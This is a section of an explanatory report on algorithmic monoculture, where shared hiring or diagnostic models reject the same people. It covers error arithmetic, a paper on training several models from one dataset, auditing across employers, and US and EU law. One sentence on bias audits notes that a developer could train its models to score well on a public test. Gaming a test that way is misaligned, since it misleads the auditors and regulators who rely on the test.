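A second assessment may help where a lottery can't, such as in deciding whether a scan shows cancer. Suppose two models each miss 10% of cancers and both miss the same 4%. A hospital that refers patients for more tests when either model flags a scan misses only that 4%, but it also has more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 8% of healthy patients, and both flag the same 3%, the hospital refers 13% of healthy patients for tests they don't need.

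Averaging many independent assessments into one score can also improve accuracy. Hedden and Raghavan make the theoretical case for this but doubt that it is practical. A combined score suits medicine better than hiring, since patients benefit from a more accurate diagnosis even if every hospital gives the same one. A job applicant with a low combined score would have that same score with every employer that used it.

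### Training several models from one dataset

A vendor with only one dataset might still be able to give its clients models that rarely all misjudge the same person. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a theoretical paper of November 2026 by Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold, sets out when this is possible. In the paper, a developer uses one dataset to train *k* models that sort people into two classes, such as qualified and unqualified. Each model must be accurate on its own, and the developer also tries to keep the conjunctive error low, meaning the chance that all *k* models misjudge the same person.

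The benchmark is to train each model on its own independent sample. If a single training run produces a model that misjudges a certain person with probability *q*, then the models from *k* independent runs all misjudge that person with probability *q*ᵏ. For *q* = 10% and five models, that probability is 1 in 100,000, but this approach takes five times as much data as training one model.

The main result concerns a developer that trains repeatedly on the same data and changes only the random seed, the number that settles the chance elements of training. It requires a training method that is pointwise replicable. This means that if the developer keeps the seed and draws a new dataset from the same population, the model's answer about any given person changes with a probability of at most ρ. The answer then depends mostly on the seed and very little on who happened to be in the data, and the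 developer can give each client a model with a different seed. If *q* is below 50%, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the draw of the dataset,

chance that all *k* models misjudge the person ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ

With *q* = 5%, ρ = 1% and five models, the limit is (0.1 + 0.1)⁵, or 0.03%.

The guarantee is weakest for the people most at risk. With ρ = 1%, it may not hold for up to 10% of possible datasets, and all five models might fail the person if one of those datasets is used. The limit also rises quickly with *q*, from about 17% when *q* is 30% to 100% when *q* is 45%, at which point the guarantee offers no protection.

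Replicable training also needs a lot of data. The amount grows roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ ρ² or faster, and 1 ÷ ρ² is 10,000 when ρ = 1%. Separate samples for five clients need only five times the usual amount, so *Monoculture Robust Learning* favours them unless the developer wants replicability for some other reason. A developer that cannot get more data can split what it has, though this makes each model less accurate. If two models trained on separate halves each misjudge 10% of people on average, the share misjudged by both is between 1% (if everyone is equally likely to be misjudged) and 10% (if the errors always fall on the same people).

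No training method can make up for people who are missing from the data. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group whose qualifications look unusual on paper. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then refuse the group's members. The chance falls to 0.7% with 5,000 people and to 0.1% with about 6,900. These figures assume that the developer samples from the whole population. Collecting more records from institutions that have always turned the group away will not help. The theory also assumes correct labels, so it does not cover records that mark qualified people as unqualified.

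A shared foundation model is another source of joint failure. Suppose a foundation model has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes each product built on it fail a certain person 90% of the time, and that without the flaw each product fails that person 1% of the time. Five products built on five independently trained foundation models would all fail the person about once in 100,000 cases. If the five shared a foundation model, they would all fail the person in 5.9% of cases, even if each vendor fine-tuned it on its own data. The paper proves the general form of this result but reports no experiments.

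### Algorithmic pluralism

Deployers can also limit how much depends on a shared model. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) argues that no set of algorithms should severely limit people's access to opportunity. It builds on Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, decisions that people must get through to reach later opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is strict, such as an absolute bar rather than a weak preference.

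Jain and colleagues' main example is an imaginary society in which a contest at age sixteen decides who becomes a warrior, the only role that brings wealth and respect. Even if every child had the same training and the contest were fair, someone gifted at scholarship or craftwork could not succeed. Jain and colleagues conclude that society should often relieve severe bottlenecks even when they have a good justification. This goes further than asking for accurate models, since a perfectly accurate test could still be the only way in.

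An employer can make a shared model less strict without replacing it, for example by letting applicants with low scores submit a sample of work instead. If ten of 20 employers did this, a person with a low score would still have a chance at ten of them. Assessing the samples takes considerable staff time when a position draws thousands of applications. The theory also does not establish how strict is too strict. No hospital can hire a doctor who has failed the licensing exam, for example, and few patients would want that rule relaxed.

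### Finding failures that no deployer can see

Hedden and Raghavan recount the case of Kyle Behm, from a book by Cathy O'Neil. Firms kept rejecting Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have detected a mental health condition. Each firm knew only about its own rejection. Even a perfect audit of an employer's decisions doesn't show whether the people it refused found work elsewhere. Applicants know about all their refusals but usually don't know which software was involved. A vendor can follow people across its own clients if it gives each applicant a single identifier, as pymetrics did, but it has no record of outcomes at employers that use a competitor.

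An outside body could count repeated refusals by linking employers' records. Each employer might use the same secret formula to replace applicants' email addresses with codes, then send only the codes and outcomes. But anyone with the formula could check whether a particular person was in the data. Employers who obtained a register of people whom many employers had refused could also use it as a blacklist.

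US regulators do not currently collect the necessary data. Companies with at least 100 employees report their workforce's demographics to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, but these reports are aggregated, so nobody can use them to follow an applicant. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain data from hiring vendors. Where even anonymous linking would intrude too much on privacy, they suggest monitoring the length of job searches through the Current Population Survey, the government's survey of employment. That might reveal an increase in long searches, but not whether a shared model caused it.

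Auditors can test each position separately without linking records. This can reveal racial gaps that pooled figures hide, as it did at pymetrics. Pooling only similar jobs can still hide these gaps. For management positions taken together, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, above the 0.8 threshold, yet five of the 34 positions had adverse impact. However, separate tests have less data for each position, and because they compare groups, they do not identify individuals whom every employer refuses.

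Auditors can also test whether different vendors' models share a bias, without any real applicants' data. Bone and colleagues argue that testing models one at a time cannot reveal the risk to the whole labour market, because that risk depends on whether the models penalise the same groups. They compared ten models and released all their prompts so that other researchers could repeat and extend the comparison. The final run took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so repeating it should not cost much.

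This kind of test covers only the model. The finished product adds instructions, thresholds and other data, which may change the result. A developer could also train its models to do well on a public test. Researchers need access to examine the products themselves, but vendors rarely give it because the way a product works is a trade secret and its records contain personal data. Pymetrics gave access only until the end of 2025 and under non-disclosure agreements. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, so they recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires this of online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

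### United States law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can violate it unintentionally if its selection method disproportionately excludes one group (disparate impact). Such a disparity can prompt an investigation, but the employer may still defend the method as necessary for the job. The applicant can then try to show that a less discriminatory method would serve the same purpose, which is difficult if the vendor keeps its alternatives secret. Even with data from pymetrics, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues could not tell whether a less discriminatory model had been available.

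This law applies to one employer's practices at a time, so it can miss a disadvantage that builds up across employers. Suppose five employers each accept 50% of one group and 45% of another, and their decisions are independent within each group. Each employer's impact ratio is 0.9, which passes the four-fifths test. But 5.0% of the second group are rejected by all five (0.55⁵), compared with 3.1% of the first (0.5⁵), a rate 1.6 times as high. If a shared model excludes people who have no protected trait in common, they have no disparate-impact claim.

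Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directs federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, but a private plaintiff usually knows about only one set of rejections, whereas a federal agency could have compared many employers.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, comes closer to addressing a shared failure because the defendant is a vendor. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, was rejected each time, and alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.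 If vendors can be liable as agents, a court could examine one product's effects at many employers together and order a change that applies to all of them. The theory would help less when products from separate vendors share a fault.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity but not by age, so it would miss the age penalty that language models from many developers share. Employers also have some discretion to decide whether the law applies to them, and Bommasani, Bana and colleagues cite research showing that this discretion limits the law's effect.

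The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers. The official worked example appears to merge the data before comparing groups, which can hide a gap at any one position. If the data included a code for each applicant, an auditor could also use it to look for systemic rejection by counting the people whom every employer had refused, but the law requires only group rates.

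State rules also focus on individual employers. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's discrimination law to automated decisions and require employers to keep related records for four years. Those records could help an investigator compare employers, but neither state requires such a comparison.

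### European Union law

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for high-risk uses of AI. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must have procedures to detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

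These duties do not yet apply. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues give their starting date as 2 August 2026, which was correct until the EU amended the Act that summer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for hiring and credit systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

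The amendment does remove one obstacle to auditing. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, which auditors need in order to compare groups. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use this information, in exceptional cases, to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers, provided the use is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. An employer can therefore examine its own results by ethnicity, but the permission does not require it to compare them with other employers' results.

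The provider's duties could correct a bias at every client of one product, which is more than a rule applied to each employer would achieve. But the duties apply to each system separately, so two vendors could both comply while their products rejected the same people. The Act's public database of high-risk systems also will not show how widely private employers share a product, because only public bodies have to register their use.

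Supervision is also divided. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, such as large language models, and many of the systems that a model's own developer or corporate group builds on it. National authorities supervise most other systems and deployers. If employers in France and Germany buy hiring tools from two independent vendors that both use OpenAI's model, the AI Office oversees the model, and French and German authorities oversee the tools. To discover that the tools reject the same applicants, those national authorities would have to compare individual records from both countries.
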